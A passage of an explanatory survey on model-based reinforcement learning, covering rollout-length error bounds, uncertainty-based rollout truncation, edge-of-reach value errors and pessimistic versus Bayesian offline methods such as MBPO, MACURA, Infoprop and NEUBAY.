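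In a test on a two-dimensional plane, the data came only from a narrow starting band, and the high rewards lay outside it. The policy trained on optimistic rollouts reached them, but MOPO never did. On D4RL, the optimistic-rollout method outscored its pessimistic baseline by about 30% overall, though not on every dataset. On the random Hopper dataset, it scored 9.2, compared with 31.7 for MOPO.

Once the agent can act again, it can learn from real outcomes instead of relying on the penalty. *WOMBET* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) studies a robot that moves from one task to another with the same dynamics but a different reward. In the first task, the robot plans with the penalized reward r − λu and keeps only trajectories with high return and low average uncertainty. In the second, it trains on a mixture of these trajectories and new experience. The penalty applies only to the old data, so new transitions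 keep their real rewards. The robot uses more old data when its value estimates fit recent experience poorly, and more new data as the fit improves.

How much pessimism to keep depends on whether the task will change after offline training. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared policies with different balances between predicted return and uncertainty. After further training, the most pessimistic policy had the highest return when the task stayed the same, but the most optimistic one did best when gravity, friction and rewards changed. Fixing a single λ offline means choosing this balance before knowing whether the task will change.

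The paper's method, HiP3, therefore trains a pool of policies offline. Once the agent can act, HiP3 selects one of them at each step based on the current state and updates only that policy. Across 12 datasets and 100,000 steps of new experience, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on unchanged tasks and 77.3 on changed ones. MBPO, which learned without the offline data, averaged 71.9 and 59.4. Cal-QL, which starts from a cautious value estimate, averaged 65.7 and 44.3.

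HiP3 had no advantage on Walker2d with medium-expert data and an unchanged task, where it scored 79.3 and Cal-QL scored 109.6. Before training resumes, HiP3 tests its policies in the new task to decide which ones to keep. When it ranked them from recorded data instead, its average score on four changed tasks fell from 82.1 to 78.4. Its performance still drops at the start of online training, as it does with earlier methods.

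## How far ahead can an agent plan with an imperfect model?

An agent can stop a rollout after k steps and bootstrap from a value estimate. Longer rollouts accumulate more model error, while shorter ones depend more on the value estimate, which the agent also learned from limited data.

Under Lobel and Parr's overlap argument, a total variation error of at most 0.01 per step guarantees that the predicted distribution overlaps the true one by at least 90% after 10 steps, but by only about 37% after 100. Errors in reward also add up. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) bounds the error in total undiscounted reward over k steps by k(k − 1)/2 times the one-step L1 error, so going from 10 steps to 20 raises the bound more than fourfold.

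### Model error and value error

Suppose the model error is at most δ for every state and action, and the estimate of the optimal value is off by at most ε_v in every state. Compare the predicted value of a k-step plan with the real return from following the plan and then acting as well as possible. The difference is at most

γ^k ε_v + ( γδ/(1 − γ) ) × (1 − q^k)/(1 − q), with q = γ(1 − δ).

The first term is the error of the value estimate, discounted by k steps. The second term follows from the overlap argument. At step t, the model misplaces at most a further δ(1 − δ)^(t−1) of the probability, and the return lost on each misplaced share is at most γ^t/(1 − γ), the largest return still available.

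If an agent carries out each plan in full before planning again, it loses at most twice this error divided by 1 − γ^k. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a bound with the same two kinds of error and a third, how far the search falls short of the best plan.

As the rollout length k grows, the bound on prediction error either falls steadily or rises and then falls, so it is lowest with no rollout or with an unlimited one. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is ε_v with no rollout and 49.7 with an unlimited one.

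An intermediate horizon can be best when model errors grow along the rollout. Suppose that all reward lies beyond the rollout, the discount factor is 0.99, value changes by at most 10 per metre, and the value estimate is off by up to 20. Suppose also that the dynamics multiply differences between states by 1.1 per step and each prediction adds an error of 1 centimetre. The error bound is then lowest after 8 or 9 steps, at 19.5, and exceeds 80 after 50 steps. With a model ten times as accurate, the best horizon is 33 steps and the bound is about 16.

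### Branched rollouts

Many earlier methods started their rollouts at the beginning of the task, so a rollout had to be as long as the task. Researchers often shortened the benchmark tasks to make this feasible. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO (model-based policy optimization), an algorithm in which rollout length does not depend on task length.

MBPO starts short *branched rollouts* from states drawn at random from the agent's real experience. For every real step, it generates 400 rollouts with an ensemble of seven networks. It then trains the policy on the simulated transitions with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm whose value estimate accounts for rewards after the rollout ends. Many rollouts of a few steps can therefore cover a 1,000-step task.

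Let ε_m be the average model error on data from the old policy, and let ε_π be the largest total variation distance between the actions of the old and new policies. For rewards between 0 and 1, Janner and colleagues prove that

J(π) ≥ J_branch(π) − 2 [ γ^(k+1) ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γ^k + 2) ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ) ].

J_branch is the return of a path that follows the old policy in the real environment up to the branching point, then the new policy in the model for k steps.

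Lengthening the rollout by one step lowers the first two terms by γ^k ε_π/(1 − γ) in total, because more of the path follows the new policy. But it raises the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ), which is at least twice that reduction, even if the model is perfect on the old data. Following the bound literally would therefore mean setting k = 0 and not using the model at all.

The 2ε_π in the last term is a worst-case allowance for the model being less accurate under the new policy. To measure the actual effect, Janner and colleagues trained models on data from one policy, continued to improve the policy without retraining the models, and recorded the models' errors. The errors grew as the policy changed, but more slowly for models trained on more data.

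When the bound uses the model's error under the new policy, ε_m′, extending a rollout from k to k + 1 steps tightens the bound as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m′. At γ = 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if ε_m′ is 90% of ε_π, and 69 steps if it is half of ε_π.

This result justifies using the model, but it guarantees nothing about the return. With ε_π = 0.01 and ε_m′ = 0.005, the bound subtracts 200 at rollout length k = 0 and 169 at k = 69, although returns cannot exceed 100. The measured ε_m′ is also an estimate. Janner and colleagues chose rollout lengths by experiment. On Hopper, the best schedule raised the length from 1 step to 15 during training.

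MBPO learned much faster than earlier methods. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, it performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On Hopper, SAC, which uses no model, learned more slowly than MBPO even when it made as many updates per real step.

Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit on Hopper. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but led to worse policies, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. With short rollouts, the predicted and real returns on Hopper were closely correlated, and across the tasks the models tended to underestimate the real return, so the policy apparently had little opportunity to exploit the model. Some offline methods do, however, use rollouts of hundreds of steps.

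This success did not carry over to every benchmark. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) ran MBPO with unchanged settings on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another collection of simulated robots. MBPO failed to improve its policy on six of them. Since MBPO without the simulated data is SAC, the paper concludes that training on this data caused the failures.

### Where to trust the model

MBPO's schedule depends only on training time, so at any moment all rollouts have the same length. But a model can be more accurate in some regions than in others. For example, a robot with data only from bare floor can reliably simulate many moves there but none on a rug. MACURA (Frauenknecht et al., 2024) therefore continues each rollout only while it stays in a region where the model is reliable.

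Let δ_E be the largest total variation error in this region, and let T be the last step before either the real or the simulated path leaves it. For rewards between 0 and 1, the real return up to that point is at least the predicted return minus

2 Σ γ^t (t + 1) δ_E, summed over t = 0, …, T.

With γ = 0.99, δ_E = 0.01 and ten steps, the error bound is 1.04, while the maximum possible return over those steps is 9.6. Errors outside the region don't matter, but the agent cannot observe when the real path would have left it. MACURA therefore checks only the simulated path and uses the ensemble's average pairwise divergence in place of the unknown δ_E.

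After each simulated step, MACURA compares the disagreement to a threshold κ. If the disagreement is below κ, MACURA keeps the transition as training data and continues the rollout. Otherwise, it discards the transition and ends the rollout. In the earlier example, the disagreement was 0.006 on dry floor and 0.63 on the rug, so any threshold between these values stops rollouts at the edge of the rug.

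MACURA sets κ from the disagreement after the first step of each rollout, which starts from a recorded state. It takes the 95th percentile of these values in each round of rollouts, averages it over all rounds so far and multiplies the result by a factor the user must tune. It also limits rollouts to ten steps, because small errors accumulate even inside the trusted region.

Unlike pessimistic methods for offline learning, this approach does not penalize the agent when a rollout ends. The agent can still drive onto the real rug and collect data there, which enlarges the region where the model is trusted. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that a penalty could hinder this growth.

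On simulated robots, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO, especially on Ant and a humanoid, and its final performance often exceeded that of SAC. It needed a good uncertainty estimate. On the humanoid, replacing the pairwise divergence between networks with the divergence of one network from the rest caused learning to diverge. Fixed thresholds also made learning unstable, because the policy can learn from rough predictions at first but needs more precise ones later.

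Setting the threshold too high led to model exploitation, as expected, but setting it too low also destabilised learning. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that very strict truncation leaves only a narrow range of simulated data, and that the value estimate then overfits to it.

Uncertainty can also be used to limit rollout length when training the model itself. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that trains an offline world model on its own multi-step predictions. The method ends each training rollout once the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, but never before the fourth step. The threshold is the uncertainty at a chosen forecast step, measured after an initial training phase.

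### Trajectory sampling

MACURA checks the uncertainty at each step separately, and its cap of ten steps only roughly limits accumulated error. To run longer rollouts, an agent needs to estimate how the uncertainty at one step affects the next.

Most methods with probabilistic ensembles, including PETS, MBPO and MACURA, use *trajectory sampling*. At every step, they pick a network from the ensemble at random and draw the next state from its predicted distribution. Disagreement among the networks adds to the predicted noise, so the simulated environment is more random than the real one.

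Suppose the robot makes ten moves across a wide carpet, where the five networks make the same predictions as on the rug (means from 0.70 to 1.10 metres, noise of 0.1 metres). After ten moves, the noise alone gives a standard deviation of 0.32 metres, while trajectory sampling gives 0.55 metres.

Trajectory sampling can also understate how wrong the model may be. It draws a new network at every step, so the networks' errors partly cancel, but a real error about the carpet would repeat with every move. If one of the five networks is exactly right, the true average distance after ten moves could be from 7 to 11 metres, depending on which one. These five possible distances have a standard deviation of 1.41 metres, but under trajectory sampling the networks' disagreement contributes a standard deviation of only 0.45 metres. Chua and colleagues also tested a variant that preserves repeated errors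 by using the same network for the whole rollout.

### Bounding-box inference

Even a single simulated step can ruin learning if the model is too simple for its environment. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a task called Go-Right. The agent must walk ten steps down a hallway to reach a prize, with a reward of −1 for each step. It wins the prize only if it arrives when a status light is at full brightness. Two more lights then come on, and each move to the right gives a reward of 3.

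The status light follows a fixed pattern that depends on its last two values, but the model's input includes only the current one. When the agent reaches the prize, the model therefore predicts a brightness of ⅓ for each prize light, a value that never occurs. The value table treats this as "off", so the agent never wins in the model.

The agents in this experiment use the model to improve their value estimates. Each update starts with a real step, continues with simulated steps and ends with the current value estimate. The agent never learned to go right with four simulated steps, and it still failed with only one. Q-learning, which updates values from real steps alone, learned a good policy.

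The agent can reduce the damage by giving less weight to targets with a high uncertainty u, in proportion to exp(−u/τ), where τ is a constant that the user tunes. The result depends on how the agent computes u:

- The variance of the predicted states is too cautious. The status light is always uncertain but rarely affects the value, so the agent hardly used the model and did no better than Q-learning.
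- The variance of the targets across 10 or 40 sampled rollouts worked well in Go-Right, because it counts only uncertainty that affects value.

The second measure failed when the number of prize lights increased from two to ten. The model treats the lights as independent, so the probability it assigns to a win falls from 1/9 to 1/59,049. With 40 samples, the chance that at least one contains a win falls from 99% to less than 0.1%. In almost every case, all the samples then show no prize, and because they don't vary, the agent trusts the model where it is wrong.

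*Bounding-box inference* ignores the probabilities and tracks only which outcomes are possible. It stores the lowest and highest possible value of each state variable, and uses the box formed by these bounds to compute the box for the next step. It includes every action that could be best for some state in the box. u is the difference between the highest and lowest resulting targets. On the carpet, the box for the average position would extend from 7 to 11 metres after ten moves, because the method doesn't account for repeated errors cancelling out.

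With hand-coded models, having ten lights did not affect this method's performance. With learned regression trees, it still outperformed Q-learning on the ten-light task, while the sampling methods failed. Its advantage was smaller with neural networks, probably because the ranges widen from layer to layer and the agent then uses the model less. The sampling methods did better with neural networks than expected because the networks' errors happened to produce more varied targets.

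The results on the acrobot were less clear. With regression trees, the simple state variance performed best, and Talvitie and colleagues could not explain why. In a version with an irrelevant random variable, bounding-box inference learned faster than Q-learning.

When the model is learned, the boxes come from outcomes in the data or from predicted quantiles, so they are not proven bounds and can be too narrow in unfamiliar states. They can also be much too wide, because the method assumes that all variables can reach their extremes at the same time.

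### Infoprop

Infoprop, introduced by Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead removes the networks' disagreement from the simulated states and records it separately. This is meant to produce rollouts that are only as random as the real environment, along with a measure of how far to trust them.

The method first fuses the predictions of the E networks into one normal distribution, giving more weight to networks that predict less noise. For a single state variable, the variance and mean are

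σ̄² = 1 / ( (1/E) Σ 1/σᵢ² ) and μ̄ = σ̄² (1/E) Σ μᵢ/σᵢ².

The variance of the networks' means around μ̄, written d², represents the model's own noise. Infoprop treats an ordinary trajectory sample x as a real outcome that has passed through a noisy channel, like a voice on a bad telephone line. It then estimates the real outcome with the update rule of the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements. The next state follows a normal distribution with

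mean μ̄ + K(x − μ̄) and variance (1 − K)σ̄², where K = σ̄²/(σ̄² + d²).

On the rug, μ̄ is 0.90 metres, σ̄² is 0.01 and d² is 0.02, so K is ⅓. If trajectory sampling produces a move of 1.20 metres, Infoprop draws its own move from a distribution with mean 1.00 and standard deviation 0.08. Over many samples, Infoprop's moves have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which is the predicted noise without the disagreement.

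The agent could produce the same moves by sampling directly from the fused distribution. Going through x is useful because the remaining variance, (1 − K)σ̄², measures the agent's uncertainty about the real outcome after seeing the sample. If all networks agree, K is 1 and this variance is zero. Infoprop converts the variance into an entropy in bits and adds up the entropies along the rollout as *information loss*. At a resolution of 1 centimetre, the loss per move is about 2.5 bits on dry floor and 5.1 bits on the rug.

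A rollout ends when the loss for any state variable exceeds a limit, either for a single step or for the whole rollout. The single-step limit is the 99th percentile of the losses on recorded transitions, which keeps the rollout near the data. The whole-rollout limit is 100 times the 1st percentile of those losses, so a rollout could run for 100 steps if every step were as precise as the best 1% of predictions on real data. The whole-rollout limit depends on the chosen resolution. A finer resolution adds the same number of bits to every step, which reduces the relative difference between precise and imprecise steps.

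Infoprop assumes that within the trusted region the ensemble is unbiased and does not underestimate the real noise. On the carpet, it would predict a distance of 9 metres after ten moves with a standard deviation of 0.32 metres, although the true average could be 7 or 11. Only the stopping rules protect the agent from this error, and they do not detect errors that all the networks share.

On Hopper, with a model trained on 120,000 real steps, Infoprop's rollouts stayed close to the real distribution for up to 100 steps, compared with maximum lengths of 11 steps for MBPO and 10 for MACURA. When all three methods could run for 100 steps, MBPO's predictions spread widely, and MACURA's were consistent at first but not over the full length.

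Policies trained on Infoprop rollouts performed at least as well as MACURA's on the four main tasks, and clearly better than MBPO's. Infoprop's rollouts were longer on average than those of the earlier methods on every task except Ant. Frauenknecht and colleagues report in their 2026 overview that the Mini Wheelbot's racing policy was also trained on Infoprop rollouts.

But more accurate rollouts did not always produce better policies. On the humanoid, performance became unstable late in training, although the simulated data still matched the real data. On Hopper, a stricter limit for single steps gave the most accurate data, but learning was the least stable. Learning became stable when the researchers added layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the policy and value networks. This suggests that the value estimate was overfitting, as in MACURA's runs with a strict threshold.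 Once the model is accurate enough, a longer horizon may therefore require changes to how the agent learns values.

### Predicting several steps at once

A *multi-step model* predicts the state k steps ahead directly from the current state and the planned actions, so it never receives its own predictions as input. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026) notes that when each step of the horizon has a separate predictor, the learning problem becomes more complex as the horizon grows. A compromise is to keep a one-step model but train it on the error of its multi-step rollouts. According to Frauenknecht and colleagues, multi-step architectures take considerably more effort to train, and simpler one-step models have often achieved the best results.

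*Hierarchical models* divide planning between two or more time scales. A coarse model plans a few distant subgoals, and a fine model finds the actions to reach the next one. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), both models predict in the same latent space, so the fine planner can use the coarse model's predictions directly as targets. This method, HWM, matched or outperformed ordinary planning with as little as a third of the planning time.

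*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called ID-WM. Its coarse model is a diffusion model that turns random noise into a state the agent could reach within 25 environment steps, without predicting the effects of actions. The planner searches for a sequence of five noise vectors that the model turns into subgoals, the last of which is close to the goal. It then uses the fine model to search for actions that lead to each subgoal in turn, starting from the agent's actual state.

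One high-level plan covers up to 125 environment steps with five coarse predictions. The fine model, which advances five environment steps at a time, would need 25 predictions. By the overlap argument, the coarse model can have almost five times the error per prediction before its guarantee becomes worse than the fine model's.

A search over noise vectors can still exploit the model, because extreme noise produces unrealistic jumps. ID-WM therefore penalises noise values above a threshold, which keeps the planned transitions similar to those in the training data.

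Zhou and colleagues tested the method on PushT, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In the version with camera images, ID-WM used an existing world model, DINO-WM, as its fine model, so a comparison with DINO-WM alone shows the effect of the hierarchy. The table gives the success rates for goals at different distances:

| Method | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps | Random start and goal |
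|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM alone | 84% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| HWM | 96% | 46% | 14% | 2% |
| ID-WM | 90% | 60% | 50% | 26% |

The hierarchy made little difference for near goals but a large difference for distant ones. When the agents received the exact state instead of images, ID-WM reached 77% of random goals, compared with 21% for a single-level model. These results don't show how much of the gain came from smaller accumulated errors, because a hierarchy also makes the search easier. ID-WM needs more time per decision than a deterministic world model, and planning becomes harder as the number of state variables grows.

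*H-JEPA* (2026) describes a hierarchy of three models, each with its own latent space. On a maze task with camera images, the hierarchy raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and used less computation for planning. Ablation experiments showed that both the longer time steps and the more abstract description of the goal contributed to the gain.

A hierarchy helps only if the agent can reach the subgoals. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls an unreachable subgoal a "model-induced fiction". *Mind the Gap* (2026) added a high-level planner to LeWorldModel, a compact latent model, without retraining that model. In some settings, the hierarchy did no better than the original planner. The paper attributes this partly to the high-level search, which chose subgoals unlike the states in the training data. Whether the hierarchy helped depended on restricting the search to familiar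 states and on how the agent carried out the plan.

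## Is pessimism needed when no new data can be collected?

In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics, left the rest of the method unchanged, and found that most of the agents failed. This result contradicts the standard account, in which an offline agent needs pessimism because its model is wrong and an agent with a perfect model should need none.

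### Failure with a perfect model

Using the true dynamics removes model uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOBILE and similar methods are all zero, and the methods become the same procedure. The table gives D4RL scores averaged over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets. Sims and colleagues propose RAVL as the remedy.

| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
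|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

The model had no errors, so model error cannot explain these failures. The only remaining difference from ordinary online learning is that the rollouts start from recorded states and stop after a few steps.

Suppose a robot's data cover the first three metres of a corridor, each move takes it one metre, and rollouts last five moves. A rollout can reach the eight-metre mark only with its last move, so the agent never tries an action from there. In the training data, the eight-metre mark appears as a next state s′ but never as a starting state s. The Bellman update

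Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

changes the value on the left and relies on the value on the right. The value of the eight-metre mark therefore influences the others, but no update ever corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach* states.

If the value network overestimates the value of the eight-metre mark, the policy learns to head for it. At γ = 0.99, 95% of the error reaches the start of a five-step rollout. The network also generalises between neighbouring states, so raising the value of the seven-metre mark tends to raise the value of the eight-metre mark, which raises the next target. In runs with a learned model and no penalty, predicted values on Walker2d grew beyond 10¹⁰.

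Model exploitation could also explain such values, but only if the policy received rewards of about 10⁸ per step in the model. The rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards.

Sims and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simple two-dimensional task. The agent again had the true dynamics, but its rollouts stopped after 10 steps instead of 30. Its performance improved at first, then collapsed as the policy began to seek edge-of-reach states. The final policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge. When the researchers inserted the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

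### Pessimism about values

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) drops the penalty on model uncertainty. It trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ min over i of Qᵢ(s′, π(s′)).

The networks' value estimates tend to be similar on states where they have been trained and to differ on edge-of-reach states, so taking the minimum lowers the value mainly there. This is still pessimism, but it applies to untrained value estimates instead of uncertain model predictions, and it works even when the model is perfect. With learned models, RAVL averages 77.3 over the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, close to MOBILE's 80.0.

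Sims and colleagues argue that penalties on model uncertainty work because they happen to lower the value of edge-of-reach states, which tend to lie far from the data, where the model is also uncertain. The evidence for this is moderate. On three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks was between 0.27 and 0.49.

The finding also depends on the benchmark. Models trained on D4RL data are very accurate over short rollouts, so a penalty has little model error to correct. On tasks with camera images, Sims and colleagues kept a penalty on model disagreement alongside RAVL because it improved performance. A robot whose model is wrong about the rug still needs some protection from that error, regardless of what happens at the end of its rollouts.

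### Averaging over plausible models

Proponents of the Bayesian alternative question the goal of pessimistic planning. The offline robot in the earlier example loses 0.48 on every trip across the rug because its policy depends only on the square it stands on. It cannot collect data for further training, but it observes what happens while it is in use. If its policy could remember earlier trips, the robot could try the rug once and take the detour from then on.

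Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, formalise this idea. Their agent maximises

E[ J(π, P̂) ], averaged over models P̂ drawn from the posterior,

where the *posterior* gives each model its probability in light of the data. Pessimistic planning uses the lowest return over the plausible models instead of the average.

Maximising this average amounts to solving a task in which the agent enters a randomly drawn model at the start of each episode without knowing which one. Ghosh and colleagues call this task an *epistemic POMDP*, short for partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden part is the identity of the model. An optimal policy needs to know only the current state and how the agent's experience has changed the probability of each model:

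b(P̂) = Pr(P̂ | data, experience) / Pr(P̂ | data).

Suppose the robot assigns probability p to the rug being harmless. If it must commit to one route for all its trips, crossing is better on average only if 0.59p exceeds 0.48, which requires p above 0.81. If it will make ten trips and can switch after a failure, one test loses at most 0.48 and may gain 0.11 on each of the ten trips, so crossing is worthwhile for any p above about 0.30. A robot that plans for the worst plausible model will not cross while a tangle remains plausible.

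Memory can also help an agent recover from a mistake within a single episode. In an example by Ghosh and colleagues, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, and an image indicates which one is unlocked. If a memoryless agent misreads the image, it tries the same locked door forever, whereas an adaptive agent remembers that the door was locked and tries another. Ghosh and colleagues prove that even the best memoryless policy, however pessimistic, can be far worse than the best adaptive one.

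The advantage depends on the robot surviving a tangle. If a tangle destroyed its motor, the robot would lose all its remaining trips, and the threshold for crossing would go back up to 0.81.

### A bandit with an untried arm

Ni and colleagues compare the two principles on a two-armed bandit, a task with two actions and no changing state. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1, so it has no information about how often arm 1 gives a reward. Predictions from an ensemble of reward models trained on these data differed about ten times as much for arm 1 as for arm 0.

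With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the agent always pulls arm 0 and earns about 50 in an episode of 100 pulls. The Bayesian agent tries arm 1 for a while and then commits to the arm that seems better. It earned slightly less than the pessimistic agent when arm 1 was worse and much more when arm 1 was better.

If the agent can remember results, trying arm 1 risks a small loss for a large possible gain. Suppose it pulls arm 1 ten times and then keeps the better arm. If arm 1 pays with probability 0.01, the agent earns about 45 instead of the 50 expected from arm 2 alone. If arm 1 pays with probability 0.99, it earns about 99. Without memory, averaging over arm 1's possible payout probabilities gives no such benefit. If they are all equally likely, both arms have an expected total of 50, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

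Ni and colleagues also prove that datasets exist on which the best Bayesian policy outperforms the best worst-case policy. The proof uses a similar bandit, in which the data rarely include the better arm. In such cases, the worst-case guarantee depends on a coverage ratio that can grow without limit. The Bayesian version first averages the errors over the posterior and can stay finite. The theorem does not show how common such datasets are.

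An agent that maximizes average return across its models gives up the lower bound on real return that worst-case planning provides. Its average also depends on the probabilities it assigns to models that the data cannot distinguish.

### NEUBAY

Applying the Bayesian principle to robots requires a posterior over their dynamics. According to Lin and colleagues, earlier methods kept a distribution over neural network weights. Newer methods approximate the posterior over dynamics directly. Ghosh and colleagues used an ensemble of value functions instead of modelling the dynamics. Most later Bayesian-inspired methods reintroduced some form of pessimism, often with short rollouts, according to Ni and colleagues.

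NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", uses no uncertainty penalty and controls overestimation with long rollouts. If the value estimate at the end of a rollout is off by ε, and the update at step j adds an error of at most δ_j, the error at the start of an H-step rollout is at most

Σ γ^j δ_j + γ^H ε, summed over j = 0, …, H − 1.

With γ = 0.99, a 5-step rollout carries 95% of ε back to the start, a 64-step rollout carries 53%, and a 512-step rollout carries 0.6%. Longer rollouts therefore rely less on untrained values and more on the model's predicted rewards, which helps only if those predictions remain accurate.

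NEUBAY trains 128 networks and keeps the 100 with the lowest error on held-out data. Each rollout starts from a recorded state and the real history that led to it, and uses the same network throughout. The policy is a recurrent network that keeps a memory across steps, so it can learn to infer from its experience which of the 100 networks is generating the rollout.

Each network applies layer normalisation to keep long rollouts stable. Here, this fixes the overall size of the network's hidden features, which limits the predicted change in state to at most √k‖W‖ per step, where k is the number of features and ‖W‖ is the size of the output weights. Even a bad rollout can therefore drift at most linearly with its length. On one HalfCheetah dataset, predictions without this normalisation diverged after about ten steps. Predictions can still be wrong within this limit.

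NEUBAY stops a rollout when the ensemble's disagreement exceeds its highest value on the dataset. The only other limit is the end of the episode, while earlier truncation methods also used uncertainty thresholds but kept rollouts short. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps.

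### What the ablations show

Ni and colleagues changed one part of NEUBAY at a time. The table gives average scores on D4RL locomotion, on NeoRL (the same three robots with narrower data) and on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot receives a reward only for reaching a goal in a maze. The AntMaze column excludes the two datasets from the largest maze, where NEUBAY scored close to zero.

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL | AntMaze |
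|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 20 models | 71.6 | 60.3 | 33.2 |
| 5 models | 65.9 | 59.8 | 28.8 |
| Truncation at the 99th percentile of disagreement | 45.1 | 36.3 | 38.4 |
| Truncation at the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 | 32.7 |
| Light penalty (λ = 0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| Heavy penalty (λ = 5) | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |
| No memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 1.3 |

Early truncation hurt performance most on the locomotion tasks. With the 90th percentile as the threshold, rollouts lasted roughly 1 to 10 steps, and scores fell to 5 or below on 16 datasets. Predicted values in these runs far exceeded the agents' actual returns. This fits the edge-of-reach explanation, because the agents had neither long rollouts nor a penalty to limit untrained values.

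The evidence that adaptation helps is weaker. Removing the memory lowered the score by only 4.3 points on D4RL locomotion and raised it by 2.1 on NeoRL, although it ruined performance on AntMaze. Most of NEUBAY's success on the locomotion tasks therefore seems to come from long rollouts. These benchmarks may also offer little opportunity for adaptation to help. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that offline benchmarks rarely test whether a policy improves with experience, and propose measuring total return over several episodes, both in environments that match the data and in changed ones.

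NEUBAY also includes some pessimism. It trains ten value networks and uses the lower of two networks' estimates in each target. This common method limits overestimation but can cause slight underestimation. Ni and colleagues also tested a standard alternative, and on that basis report that the method plays a secondary role.

Long rollouts can also work without a Bayesian agent. ADM-v2, a method developed at the same time, simulates whole episodes of up to 1,000 steps and performs well with an uncertainty penalty. Its long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could hurt performance when the penalty was light.

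### Where pessimism still wins

On all four benchmarks that Ni and colleagues tested, the best pessimistic method had a higher average score than NEUBAY. The gap was small on D4RL locomotion (80.1 for NEUBAY against 83.6) and larger on NeoRL (64.7 against 73.3). On Adroit, where a simulated robotic hand manipulates objects, NEUBAY averaged 21.1, compared with 28.1 for the best model-based pessimistic method. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3 of them.

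Adding a penalty raised NEUBAY's score on some datasets, from 54.2 to 105.8 on Hopper with medium data, from 24.5 to 48.2 on Hopper with random data, and from 20.8 to 35.9 on a pen-handling task with human demonstrations. Each dataset needed a different penalty weight, and a purely offline agent has no reliable way to find it.

NEUBAY averaged 28.8 on AntMaze, including the largest maze, while LEQ, the best model-based method, averaged 64.9. LEQ is pessimistic about values, training its estimates towards the lower end of the possible targets. Penalising model disagreement made NEUBAY worse on the same benchmark, so the type of pessimism matters as well as the amount. Ni and colleagues attribute NEUBAY's difficulties to narrow data, hard-to-model contacts between the robot and its surroundings, and rewards too sparse to guide exploration.

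### Which datasets favour which approach?

Ni and colleagues sort the 33 datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and how much of the environment it covers. The last column shows the number of datasets on which NEUBAY was the best method or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

| Type of data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
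| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

With low-quality data, an agent gains little by staying close to the recorded behaviour, and heavy penalties significantly lowered NEUBAY's scores on six of the eight such datasets in the ablation. Data with moderate coverage is varied enough for the models to support long rollouts. Pessimism usually does better with narrow data from a competent policy, because the recorded behaviour is worth keeping and the models were trained on little else. Exceptions include the random Hopper data, where a penalty nearly doubled the score. This pattern was drawn from the same 33 datasets that it explains, so it needs testing on new ones.

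The choice also depends on what happens after training. Ni and colleagues argue in a position paper that a very pessimistic policy gives some useful actions almost no probability, which makes them hard to rediscover when the agent resumes learning. HiP3's results are consistent with this, since the most optimistic policies did best once the task had changed. A policy that stays fixed after training and has no memory cannot benefit from trying an uncertain action. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the uncertainty penalty for safety-critical uses.

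## Can uncertainty estimates keep an agent safe while it acts?

A penalty lowers the value of risky plans but does not rule them out. Suppose a robot's direct route to the dock passes an open staircase. The direct route has a return of 0.59 if the robot doesn't fall, and a detour has a return of 0.48. If a fall ends the trip with a return of −1, the robot will choose the direct route as long as the probability of falling is below 6.9%. If that probability is 5%, a robot that makes ten trips a day will fall once every two days on average.

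### Average cost and single runs

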